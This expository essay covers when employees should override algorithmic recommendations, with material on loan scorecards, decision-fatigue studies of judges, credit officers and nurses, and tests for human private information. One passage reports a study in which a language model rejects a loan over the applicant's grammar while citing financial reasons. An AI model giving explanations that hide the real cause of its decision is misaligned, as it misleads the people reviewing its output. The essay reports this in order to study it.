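# Human override of algorithmic recommendations in high-volume decisions

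## The decisions, the recommendations and the case for letting people correct them

Many organisations make routine decisions in two steps. An algorithm recommends what to do in a case, and an employee accepts or overrides the recommendation. Lenders, hospitals, courts, retailers and welfare offices all make decisions this way, often in thousands of similar cases at a time. Researchers study when overrides improve decisions, who should have the authority to override, and whether the organisation can use the overrides to improve the algorithm.

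A lender's office might decide 1,000 applications for small loans a week. Five clerks share the work, so each handles 40 applications a day and has about twelve minutes for each. A clerk opens an application and sees the applicant's answers, an extract from a credit bureau and a one-word recommendation, "approve" or "decline". She can agree or disagree with the recommendation. She may know something that isn't on the screen, perhaps because the applicant rang that morning to explain a missed payment.

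The recommendation on the screen has traditionally come from a scorecard. The FDIC (2024), a US bank supervisor, explains how banks build one in a March 2007 chapter of its manual for examiners of credit-card lending. A modeller takes a sample of past applications, normally at least 1,000 accounts that turned out good, 1,000 that turned out bad and about 750 rejected applicants. The modeller then picks the few characteristics that best predict repayment, such as earlier credit performance, current debts or time at the present address. Each answer earns points, which add up to a score, and management sets a cut-off below which the bank does not lend. Some banks also set a band of scores within which a person takes a fresh look at the application.

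### Recommendation, override and discretion

A recommendation is the action or prediction that an algorithm proposes for one case, and that a person may accept or change. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) expresses this in notation in a study of bail judges. X is the recorded information, meaning the facts about a case that the algorithm receives as input. The algorithm turns X into a risk a(X) between 0 and 1, then compares that risk with a threshold s. In the lender's case, it recommends approving the application if a(X) ≤ s and declining it otherwise. The recommendation on the clerk's screen therefore combines a prediction about the applicant with management's choice about how much risk to take, and she can disagree with either.

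A recommendation also has some influence on decisions beyond that of the prediction behind it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright interprets this to mean that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it. That seems plausible for loan decisions too, since a clerk who approves a loan against a "decline" recommendation has to explain the decision if the borrower defaults.

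An override is a person's decision not to follow a system's recommendation in a particular case. Lenders sort overrides by direction. The Open Risk Manual, an online reference work, defines a high-side override as rejecting an applicant the system would accept, and a low-side override as accepting one the system would reject. Discretion is the authority to override, whether or not anyone uses it. A clerk who agrees with all 200 recommendations she receives in a week may still have had full discretion.

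Overriding one case is different from changing the system, though the two can look alike in the records. Suppose a clerk approves everyone who falls up to twenty points short of the cut-off. Each approval counts as an override, but she has learnt nothing about these applicants and just wants a lower cut-off. If she is right, the remedy is to lower it for everybody, since otherwise an applicant's chances depend on which of the five clerks opens the file.

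Bank supervisors have long worried about frequent overrides. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, lists excessive overrides among the misuses its examiners had found, and requires management to track how overridden cases perform. When a score begins to fail, it suggests changing the system by reviewing the lending strategy, managing the cut-off, or developing a new model. According to the FDIC manual, a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off at all, although the manual accepts a temporary rise while a bank gains confidence in a new system. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* concludes that frequent overrides suggest a mismatch between the score and the lender's own policies.

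In an appeal, the applicant asks the lender to reconsider and may bring evidence that nobody in the office had, such as proof of an error in a credit report. The San Francisco Fed text records the concern that consumers may have no opportunity to correct such an error, so that the lender decides on wrong data. Giving clerks full discretion would not solve this, because they see the same wrong entry. If an appeal succeeds, the lender might override the recommendation, or correct the entry and run the score again.

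### The argument

The case for letting the clerk correct the system, and for asking her to say why, rests on six premises.

1. People who decide many cases become inconsistent or tired.
2. Algorithms are steadier, and often more accurate, on recorded information.
3. People hold private information: facts bearing on the outcome that they have and the algorithm does not.
4. They can tell when that information matters.
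5. Their reasons can carry it to the system.
6. The power to correct the system preserves their autonomy.

The conclusion is that employees should override with reasons, and that the system should learn from those reasons while employees keep their autonomy.

Premise 1 covers plain inconsistency as well as decision fatigue, the hypothesis that making many decisions in a row lowers the quality of the later ones. Together, premises 1 and 2 are, if anything, an argument for removing the clerk. The evidence for premise 2 is extensive and goes back decades. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) discusses the psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in 1954 that simple statistical rules predict people's behaviour at least as well as clinicians do. Recht also reports the results of two later meta-analyses. In 2000, Grove and colleagues gathered 136 predictions. The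 mechanical rule was ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were roughly level in 48%, and the clinicians were substantially better in less than 6%. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues examined 48 predictions and found that the statistics did better in 52%, the two were comparable in 38%, and the clinicians did better in 10%.

Recht also explains why the result is so regular, and the explanation limits how far the result applies. Meehl compared clinician and rule on the same data, on questions with few possible answers, and judged both by their average success. Under those conditions the rule is nearly unbeatable, because one prediction scores best on average for all the people who share the same recorded facts, and counting past cases will find it as long as the future resembles the past. A clerk who took a phone call this morning has data that the rule lacks,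 so Meehl's comparison does not settle what she should do, and premises 2 and 3 can both be true.

Premises 1 and 3 are hard to separate because they describe the same person. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, write the machine's prediction as f(X) and the human's as g(X, U, ε). U stands for what the person can see and the algorithm cannot, and ε for influences that carry little or no information, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. An office that gives its clerks discretion so that they can use U also lets ε affect their decisions. Whether that discretion is worthwhile depends mostly on premise 4, and the answer may vary from person to person. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better.

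Premise 5 requires more than correct overrides. A clerk can be right about an applicant and still type "spoke to customer" in the reason box, which provides no information for improving the system. Premise 6 differs because it could hold even if overrides increased errors. The office would then have to decide how many extra errors to accept for the sake of its employees' autonomy.

### When an override helps

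Let p be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, given everything the clerk knows, including that the system made it. If there are only two options, the other one is right whenever the recommendation is wrong, so following the recommendation is a mistake with probability p and overriding it is a mistake with probability 1 − p. If both mistakes are equally bad, an override helps on average only when the recommendation is more likely wrong than right (p > 1/2).

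This condition is hard to meet when the system is good. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, a clerk who knows nothing special about an applicant starts at p = 0.1. Even if a bad feeling raises that to 0.3, following the recommendation is still the better choice. By Bayes' rule, overriding is better only if what she knows is more than nine times as likely to turn up when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. A phone call that explains a missed payment may or may not meet that standard, since many people who go on to default have explanations too.

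Errors seldom cost the same. Let F be the cost of following a wrong recommendation and V the cost of overriding a right one. Overriding is better when pF > (1 − p)V, which rearranges to

p > V / (F + V).

Say that a bad loan costs the lender $5,000 and that turning away a good customer forgoes $1,000. When the system recommends approval, F is 5,000 and V is 1,000, so the clerk should override once the chance of a bad loan exceeds one sixth. When it recommends declining, the costs swap places and she needs to be more than five-sixths sure that the applicant would repay. An applicant with a 30% chance of default will probably repay, and in that sense a "decline" is probably wrong. Lending still loses money: a 70% chance of gaining $1,000 against a 30% chance of losing $5,000 comes to an expected loss of $800. "This one will probably pay" is a natural thing for a clerk to think, and at these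 prices it is not enough. (With more than two options, such as a smaller loan or a guarantor, she must also pick the right alternative.)

Over the office's whole week, 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and in 40 of those 100 a clerk has decisive facts. Again treating all errors as equally serious, if the clerks override only those 40, they reduce the errors from 100 to 60 by changing just 4% of the recommendations.

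Suppose instead that the clerks override in those 40 cases and also, on hunches no better than chance, in 100 of the other 960. Only 60 of those 960 recommendations are wrong, or 6.25%, so about 6 of the extra overrides correct an error and about 94 create one. The week ends with roughly 148 errors, compared with 100 if the office had forbidden overrides. It takes only about 46 random overrides, fewer than one in twenty of the remaining cases, to cancel the benefit of the 40 good ones. Real hunches are perhaps better than chance, but even if they made the clerks three times as likely to pick a wrong recommendation to override, the week would still end with more than 120 errors.

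### Scores and language models as advisers

The arithmetic is the same whatever produces the recommendation, but the tools that produce it have been changing. The older kind is very simple. In the 1920s, as Recht recounts, the sociologist Ernest Burgess marked Illinois parolees 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors and added up the marks. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Most risk tools in criminal justice still use classical statistics of this sort, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one in use that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A score of this type uses a fixed set of fields, ignores everything else, and gives the same number whenever the entries are the same.

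The language models of 2025 and 2026 can read the whole file and return a verdict with written reasons. According to Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), AI may now score, risk-rate and benchmark a corporate borrower before the banker calls, and one vendor's platform may combine a predictive score with a model that drafts the credit memo. Such models leave the clerk with less private information. Her note of the applicant's phone call is private if the recommendation comes from a scorecard, but not if it comes from a model that reads the notes.

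Some relevant information is still missing from the file. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a prototype at the Austrian lender Erste Bank in which a language model checked 11 corporate loan applications against 36 rules from the bank's lending policy. The model flagged 11 of the 13 policy exceptions the bank already knew about and found others that staff had overlooked, but it also raised some false alarms. It missed one exception because the file listed covenants, a borrower's contractual promises, from a previous loan, and the model could not determine which loan they applied to. The account manager could presumably have answered that immediately. The system could not complete other checks because the facts were in documents it could not open.

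Language models are also less consistent than a scorecard, which matters for premise 2. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took US consumers' complaints about financial firms and had two models rewrite each complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to preserve every fact. Three AI systems, including GPT-5-mini, were then asked what remedy the complainant should get. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time. Changing a relevant fact affected the systems' decisions at least 49 times as much as changing the style. But a scorecard doesn't use the prose, so its results don't vary with style.

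The written reasons also may not show the clerk where to look. *Biases in the Blind Spot*, a 2026 paper on what language models leave out of their explanations, gives the example of a loan application in which only the English changes and the applicant's finances stay the same. The model rejects the application when it has frequent grammatical errors, citing a credit score too low to approve, but approves it when the English is flawless, citing low debts and a stable profession. A clerk who checked either explanation against the file would find that the figures matched.

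## Fatigue and inconsistency in repeated decisions

Premise 1, that people who decide many cases become inconsistent or tired, combines several faults, and a clerk could have any one of them without the others.

Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. For example, one clerk may approve an application that another would decline, even when neither is tired. An example of decision fatigue would be a clerk declining her 38th application of the day when she would have approved it at nine in the morning.

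Alert fatigue occurs only when a machine issues alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for a doctor's declining response to a type of alert after repeated exposure to it. Similarly, a clerk might stop reading an "address not verified" warning that appears on every second file. A lapse of vigilance is a failure to notice something rare while keeping watch for it. For example, after agreeing with sixty good recommendations in a row, the clerk might approve the sixty-first without noticing that it is wrong.

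The idea of decision fatigue grew out of ego depletion, an older theory that self-control draws on a limited mental resource. Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, accept that decision fatigue exists but note that several preregistered tests failed to reproduce ego depletion. Newer accounts drop the resource and describe mental effort as something people try to avoid, especially when tired. A tired person therefore gathers less information and falls back on a default. But researchers often decide what counts as the default after they have seen the data.

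### Credit officers and parole judges

*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) examined 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers at a bank made in March 2016 on companies' requests to restructure their loans. The bank's algorithm had already handled 64,950 straightforward requests, so the officers got the harder ones, about 46 a day each. They approved 40%, so rejection was the default. For a typical request, the chance of approval was 36% before 11 a.m. It was about four percentage points lower between noon and 2 p.m., recovered by 3 p.m. and dropped again after 5 p.m.

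Baer and Schnall then estimate what the dips cost. Their model predicts that if the officers had decided every request as they did before 11, there would have been 569 more approvals, 32 more loans repaid and $509,023 more collected in that month. The dollar figure is much less certain than the dips. It comes from comparing approved and rejected borrowers with the same recorded characteristics, and it treats the whole difference in repayment as an effect of approval. But officers who know something that the record leaves out may approve the borrowers who were going to repay anyway. The figure also amounts to nearly $16,000 per extra loan repaid, while the median balance was $3,570, so a few large loans may account for most of it.

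The dips themselves are harder to attribute to differences between requests. An electronic queue assigned the requests, so officers could not save the easy ones for the morning, and requests decided around noon were no less likely to end in repayment than early ones. However, the study has no direct evidence of fatigue. The log records when an officer registered a decision, but not when she last took a break or what other paperwork she did between decisions.

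The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from a study of judges. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day at about six minutes each, with one break for a snack and another for lunch. Judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of the day or just after a break, but the share fell nearly to zero by the end of a session. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges tire and fall back on the easier answer, which is to leave the prisoner where he is.

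The decline in favorable parole rulings that Danziger and colleagues found within each session is evidence of fatigue only if the order of cases has nothing to do with their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed lawyers and a parole judge and concluded that the order was not random. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and within a session the prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Prisoners without a lawyer won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for lawyers, but they did not report how much smaller it became, as Chatziathanasiou (2022) points out in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*.

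Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, suggested that the decline in favourable rulings before a break could occur without fatigue. He simulated a judge who never tires and decides every case on its merits, but who will not start a case that looks too long to finish before the break. Favourable rulings take longer (7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2 for refusals), so most of the cases the judge postpones are favourable ones. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. The last rulings before a break are therefore nearly all refusals, and the postponed case opens the next session, which raises the favourable share again. The simulated decline resembled the real one in shape and size. To produce it, the judge needs only a rough idea of how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness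 of the file.

Danziger and colleagues also left the last 5% of cases in each session out of their main graph. In Glöckner's simulations, this omission made the decline steeper. It even produced a decline for a simulated judge who could not predict how long the next case would take, as long as each ruling slightly resembled the previous one.

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), a team that includes two of the original researchers, collected new data on 804 rulings in the same setting for *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. They found a weaker pattern, with parole falling from about 60% to about 30% over a session. The decline remained when they accounted for lawyers in several ways, and they found little sign that judges were aiming for a particular session length. They also report that, according to officials, the Prison Service set the order of cases at random, whereas Danziger and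 colleagues had written that it depended on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived. The course of a session therefore probably does affect parole decisions, but perhaps half as much as first reported. Meier and colleagues leave open whether the cause is fatigue, hunger or mood.

### Nurses at the end of a shift

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, designed a test to avoid these problems. A journal accepted their hypotheses and analysis plan before they had access to the data, so they could not choose comparisons based on the results. The data cover 231,076 calls and 174 nurses on Sweden's medical advice line, where nurses use a five-point scale to rate how urgently each caller needs to see someone in person. If fatigue matters, a tired nurse should more often give her usual rating for that kind of complaint.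 She might also rate calls as more urgent to be safe.

The main comparison used the afternoon hours when two shifts overlapped. On average, nurses on the morning shift had by then worked 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while nurses on the afternoon shift had worked 0.6 hours and taken four. Both groups took calls from the same queue in nearly random order, so they faced the same kinds of callers at the same time of day and differed mainly in how long they had been working. Another comparison was between calls shortly before a break and calls shortly after it.

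Andersson and colleagues found no sign of decision fatigue in four tests (two predictions, each tested in two comparisons). In all four, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. Nurses were slightly less likely to give their usual rating before breaks than after them, which is the opposite of the predicted effect.

The comparisons used only a small part of the full sample, with 9,648 calls in the shift comparison and fewer than 5,000 in the one around breaks. Andersson and colleagues planned to detect an odds ratio of 1.5, which is the difference between choosing an option 40% of the time and 50% of the time. Where shifts overlapped, the odds ratio for giving the usual rating was 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.20. The bank's lunchtime dip is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.2, at the upper limit of that interval.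 The original parole decline, by Glöckner's calculation, corresponds to an odds ratio of 35, far larger than any effect found among the Swedish nurses. The nurses had decision-support software to guide them through each call, which may have kept them steadier than a judge working from a case file.

The wider medical literature is split. In *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) found, across 82 studies, that 45% of the quantitative tests showed significant evidence of decision fatigue, far more than the 5% or so expected by chance. But they also found that the studies defined the concept inconsistently and measured it poorly. Researchers who can decide after seeing the results whether fatigue should make doctors prescribe more or less will find it more often than it occurs. One well-planned test that finds no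 effect should therefore probably count for more than several loosely planned tests that find one, at least on the question of whether fatigue has a large effect in every job.

### Patterns without fatigue

Most of these studies use the hour, or the number of cases so far, as a stand-in for tiredness, but other things change over a day too. For example, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of the Swedish calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this rise is more likely to come from different people calling in the evening, when local clinics are closed, than from decision fatigue. Fresh and tired nurses who took calls at the same hour gave the highest rating at nearly the same rate.

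A lender's approval rate can fall during the day just because the mix of applicants changes. Suppose a clerk approves 60% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones at every hour of the day. If two-thirds of the morning's applicants are salaried but only one-third of the afternoon's are, her approval rate falls from 50% in the morning to 40% in the afternoon.

Differences between patients, rather than fatigue, may also explain changes in prescribing over the day in a large study of Australian family doctors. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) analysed 262,456 consultations. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in 10% of the first consultations of the day and 16.6% of the fortieth, while prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, fell from 4.7% to 1.9%. Both changes fit the decision fatigue hypothesis,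 because patients often want antibiotics but may need persuading to take a statin. Opioid prescriptions should have risen for the same reason as antibiotic prescriptions, but they did not. The analysis adjusted for factors including the patient's age and sex, but not for the reason for the visit. If people with sore throats ring in the morning and take whatever slot is left in the late afternoon, antibiotic prescriptions will rise over the day even if the doctors are not tired.

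### What a fixed rule removes

The case for an algorithm depends little on decision fatigue, because the credit officers differed from one another far more than each officer's decisions varied over the day. One officer's odds of approving a comparable request were almost ten times those of a colleague of the same rank. If the colleague would approve 36% of such requests, that officer would approve about 84%. The worst hour of the day changed the approval rate by only four percentage points. Officers may well have had private information about particular borrowers, but the queue assigned requests more or less at random within each rank, so this should mostly average out over the 900 or so requests that a typical officer handled. The remaining differences between officers are largely noise, and an applicant's chances depended heavily on which officer received the request.

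A scorecard gives the same answer whoever is on duty. The benefit is easiest to see with estimates. Let b be the average error in the clerks' estimates of an applicant's risk, and let σ be the standard deviation of the estimates around their own average. Their mean squared error is then

b² + σ².

A fixed rule has σ = 0 for applicants with the same recorded information, so it is more accurate than the clerks whenever its squared average error is smaller than their squared average error plus their variance, σ². If the clerks are right on average but their estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, whatever the cause, their mean squared error is 100. A scorecard that overstates everyone's risk by 8 points has a mean squared error of 64, so it is more accurate than the clerks. One that overstates it by 12 points has a mean squared error of 144, so it is less accurate.

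The cause does matter for other remedies. An office whose clerks tire can give them more breaks or shorter days. At the bank, though, even if every decision had been as generous as those before 11 a.m., the approval rate would have risen only from 40% to 42%, and the gaps between officers would have remained. Chatziathanasiou objects for a related reason to writers on AI in law repeatedly citing hungry judges. If the problem is mostly scheduling, or mostly disagreement between judges, blaming hunger misdescribes what the software is supposed to fix and damages trust in the courts on weak evidence.

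The evidence therefore supports the weaker form of premise 1. People are inconsistent, often badly so, but it is much less clear that making decisions tires them over a working day. A fixed algorithm removes the inconsistency whether or not fatigue contributes to it, but only to the extent that people follow the algorithm, and five clerks who override it as they please can bring all the inconsistency back.

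### Checking instead of deciding

Once an algorithm makes the recommendation, the clerk's job changes from deciding to checking, which may be more tiring, or at least duller. Hospitals have long experience with this kind of checking. When a doctor prescribes a drug that appears on the patient's allergy list, the system shows an alert, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed many kinds of alerts in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found average override rates of 46% to 96%. For drug allergy alerts, Légat and colleagues report rates from about 69% to over 90%. The rates also tend to rise over time. At two large medical centres, doctors overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013.

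Many of the alerts are bad, so these numbers don't necessarily measure alert fatigue. Systems warn about whole classes of drugs when only one drug caused a reaction, and allergy lists are unreliable. Légat and colleagues describe patients whose records listed a penicillin intolerance although a skin test had been negative. Of the 55 who came back within a year, 20 had the allergy entered in their records again without a proper reason. If nine alerts in ten are false, a doctor who overrides 90% of them may be making no mistakes. The reasons doctors enter for overriding alerts, such as that the patient has taken the drug before, are often sensible. Légat and colleagues found one study of outcomes, which reported that overridden allergy alerts seldom led to harm.

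People with alert fatigue would respond to a smaller share of alerts over time, even though the alerts were as good as before. Detecting this requires measuring the quality of the alerts as well as the override rate. Alert fatigue is still a real danger, because a doctor who has dismissed nine false alerts in a row may dismiss the tenth without reading it.

Loan recommendations are mostly right, which encourages reviewers to accept them with little scrutiny. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) describes an experiment in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 résumés using AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with a better AI put in less effort, accepted its recommendations more readily, and ended up less accurate than those with a worse AI. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because 44 résumés are not enough to exhaust a professional recruiter. The recruiters seem instead to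 have made a reasonable decision to save effort, but taken it too far.

A simple model from contract theory, the part of economics that deals with paying for effort an employer cannot see, shows why better systems make this worse. Let q be the probability that a recommendation is wrong, d the probability that a clerk who checks properly catches the error, and c what the effort of checking is worth to her. The lender cannot observe whether she checks. It can only pay a bonus B for each case in which no error gets through. If she does not check, she gets the bonus with probability 1 − q. If she does, the probability is 1 − q(1 − d), which is higher by qd. She therefore checks only if qdB ≥ c, or

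B ≥ c / (qd).

Suppose a lender pays a reviewer a bonus for each case that turns out fine, and a proper check costs her 10 cents' worth of effort and catches 80% of errors. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, the bonus must be at least $1.25 per case to make checking worthwhile for her. If it is wrong in 1%, the bonus must be at least $12.50, and the lender pays it almost every time because almost every case turns out fine whether she checks or not. Checking also saves the lender less when errors are rarer. If a missed error costs $5,000, checking saves an average of $400 per case at the 10% error rate and $40 at the 1% rate. At one error in 1,000, the lender would have to offer a $125 bonus to save $4, so it would do better to stop paying for vigilance, even though some errors would still get through.

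Paying the clerk for each error she catches would be far cheaper, but the lender would have to know that it was an error. When she turns down an applicant the system would have accepted, nobody finds out whether he would have repaid.

People who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and ask permission for some of them, are in a similar position to the clerk. Someone who approves 95% of an agent's proposals may be reading them all and finding one in twenty wrong, or she may be approving everything that doesn't look strange. One way to find out is to plant a few proposals that the organisation knows to be wrong and count how many she stops. Planting flawed applications in the lender's office would also make errors less rare, and the lender could pay the clerk for catching them.

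## Private information: what people know that the system does not

A clerk who checks every recommendation carefully will still miss an error if everything she knows agrees with the score. Premise 3 is that people often know more than the system does. Some of what looks like extra knowledge isn't, so we need to define the term before we can test the premise against evidence.

Let Y be the outcome, such as whether an applicant defaults, and let X be the recorded information, which the clerk and the algorithm both have. V is whatever only the clerk has. (The letter stood for a cost in an earlier formula, but from here on it has this meaning.) Angelova and colleagues use the same letters and call all of V private information, whether or not it predicts anything. A narrower sense is more useful here. V counts as private information only if it changes the probability of the outcome for someone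 who already knows X:

P(Y | X, V) ≠ P(Y | X).

Suppose 20% of applicants with a certain record default. A quarter of them call the office to explain a missed payment, and 5% of these callers default, compared with 25% of the rest. The call is private information because it helps the clerk predict default better than the record alone does. If callers and non-callers defaulted equally often, knowing about the call wouldn't help. A fact also doesn't help if the record already captures its effect. Divorced applicants may default more often than others, but if divorce leads to default only through missed payments and new debts, and the credit extract lists both, hearing about the divorce adds nothing.

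Real private information may still improve predictions only slightly. If the algorithm gives all these applicants a risk of 20%, its average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Someone who knows who rang would estimate 5% or 25%, reducing the average to 0.1525, an improvement of about 5%. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) points out that additional information can never raise the expected squared error of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who gives each fact its proper weight. Real clerks may give a fact the wrong weight, so additional information can increase their error.

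A fact can also change the probability without changing the right decision. If private information from a phone call lowers a lender's estimate of an applicant's default risk from 40% to 30%, the lender should still decline the loan. But facts that are too weak to change a decision separately may change it together. In an example from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a warning from either the person or the AI alone puts the chance of a disease at only 6.5%, while both warnings together can raise it above the threshold for acting.

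### Four lookalikes

People often override a recommendation because they have a different goal from the system's. A clerk may approve a loan because the applicant needs a car to get to work, which the score does not predict, even if the clerk knows nothing more about the applicant's chance of repaying. Such overrides can be proper. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, for example, that judges may weigh deterrence or retribution at sentencing. But better predictions won't resolve a disagreement about goals, and the organisation has to decide which goals count.

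People also override an algorithm because they tolerate more or less risk than its recommendations allow. A judge who releases more defendants than the algorithm recommends may still rank them by risk exactly as it does. Angelova and colleagues remove this difference by holding the release rate fixed. For a judge who releases 70% of defendants, they estimate how many of the 70% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been rearrested, and compare that with the judge's own results. A judge who does better or worse than the algorithm must be ranking defendants differently, because one who differed only in leniency would match it.

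Even a different ranking may come from a better or worse reading of the same facts. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared three radiologists with eight algorithms on 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists were no better on average at detecting a collapsed lung. But there were 148 patients for whom all eight algorithms gave a positive answer, and the radiologists correctly cleared 19% to 48% of the patients in this group who did not have the condition. They also missed 7% to 27% of those who did. They saw only the X-ray, so they had no private information, and a better model could in principle learn to read the image as they do. (The correct answer was the majority view of five other radiologists, so some of the advantage may be a shared habit of reading.)

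A hunch is harder to classify. A clerk may feel uneasy about an applicant without being able to say why. Her unease may come from private information, such as the applicant's hesitation over his employer's name, or from her own bad mood. Angelova and colleagues mention whether the local football team won that week as an example of information that judges have and algorithms lack, but that is unrelated to the defendant. The two kinds of hunch may feel the same to the person who has them, and only a record of outcomes can distinguish them.

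### Three hard cases

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi classify a defendant's remorse as information and his demeanour as noise. But a judge sees remorse largely through demeanour, so this distinction is hard to apply in a courtroom. Under the definition, a judge's impression of remorse counts as information only if, among defendants with the same record, those who seem remorseful to the judge offend less or return to court more often. This may be true of only some judges, because some people read faces better than others. Even if a trait predicts the outcome, the law may forbid a judge to use it, as it might with race.

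A shop manager's system recommends ordering 200 loaves for Saturday, but she knows that the council will close the road outside. If the system has no data on roadworks, the closure is private information and she should probably order less. But if the road closed a week ago and the system forecasts from last week's sales, the drop in customers is already in X, and she would count it twice if she cut the order further. She can't tell whether her knowledge is private unless she knows what data the system received.

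A patient's record may list a blood thinner that she tells the doctor she stopped taking a month ago. Her statement is private information because the system doesn't have it and it changes the bleeding risk estimated from the record alone. It is evidence that the record is wrong, but not proof, since patients do mix up their pills. Once the doctor corrects the record, the information is no longer private, and the system can use it in the next recommendation.

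### A test for private information

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, an earlier paper from the same group as the X-ray comparison, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test that does not require people to say what they know. It starts from the hypothesis that the person adds nothing. If that is true, her decisions are unrelated to the outcomes among cases with the same X.

1. Collect past cases with their recorded information, the person's decisions and the outcomes.
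2. Pair up cases whose recorded information is identical, or as close as possible.
3. Count the errors in the decisions as people made them.
4. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two decisions. Count the errors again.
5. Repeat the fourth step many times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the shuffled ones, luck is an unlikely explanation.

Someone who has only the recorded facts cannot distinguish two cases in which those facts are identical. So when the pairs match exactly, a person cannot pass the test just by interpreting those facts more skilfully.

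Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors who decided whether to hospitalise 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score uses nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time. Hospitalising everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. It would have caught 98% of the patients who needed hospital care, while the doctors caught 99%.

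The doctors seem to have used information that the score lacks, although the score looks like the better choice on accuracy alone. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed an error in only 2. The swap made no difference in the other 956 because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. If the doctors had known nothing extra, the 44 pairs should have split about evenly. The doctors could have known, for example, whether a patient used blood thinners, which the score leaves out and the patient's record may too.

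The doctors had information beyond the nine facts, but a model with the whole medical record might have had much of it too. Admission may also have affected the outcome, because an urgent procedure in hospital counted as proof that the patient needed to be there, and a patient sent home could not have one unless she came back. Alur and colleagues reduced this problem by also counting discharged patients who died or returned within 30 days. It also helped that specialists, rather than the emergency doctors, usually decided on the procedures. A lender would have more trouble, because it never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid.

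The test is even weaker when a decision is meant to change the outcome. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, applied it to five advisers at Georgia State University, who held 5,269 meetings with students in a trial of algorithm-assisted advising. Five types of intervention passed the test. The advisers' notes described money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances that were missing from the administrative data. In an example based on a real case, an adviser arranged a timetable with nearby classrooms for a student whose medical condition made long walks impossible.

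However, Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on records, actions and outcomes alone cannot establish this expertise. Suppose an adviser recommends tutoring to students at random, and tutoring helps everyone. The students she picks will do better than identical students she doesn't pick, so the test will show a connection even though she knew nothing extra about them. Conversely, an adviser who is good at spotting students in trouble may seem to do harm, because the students she helps still get lower grades than the rest. The notes are therefore necessary evidence.

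### Child welfare screeners and faulty scores

Workers on the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk cases uninvestigated. The county later discovered that faulty database queries had returned zeros instead of real values, so some of the scores were wrong.

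De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases where it was too low and about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked as needing approval to drop, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Lower on the scale, they showed little sign of noticing scores that were too high.

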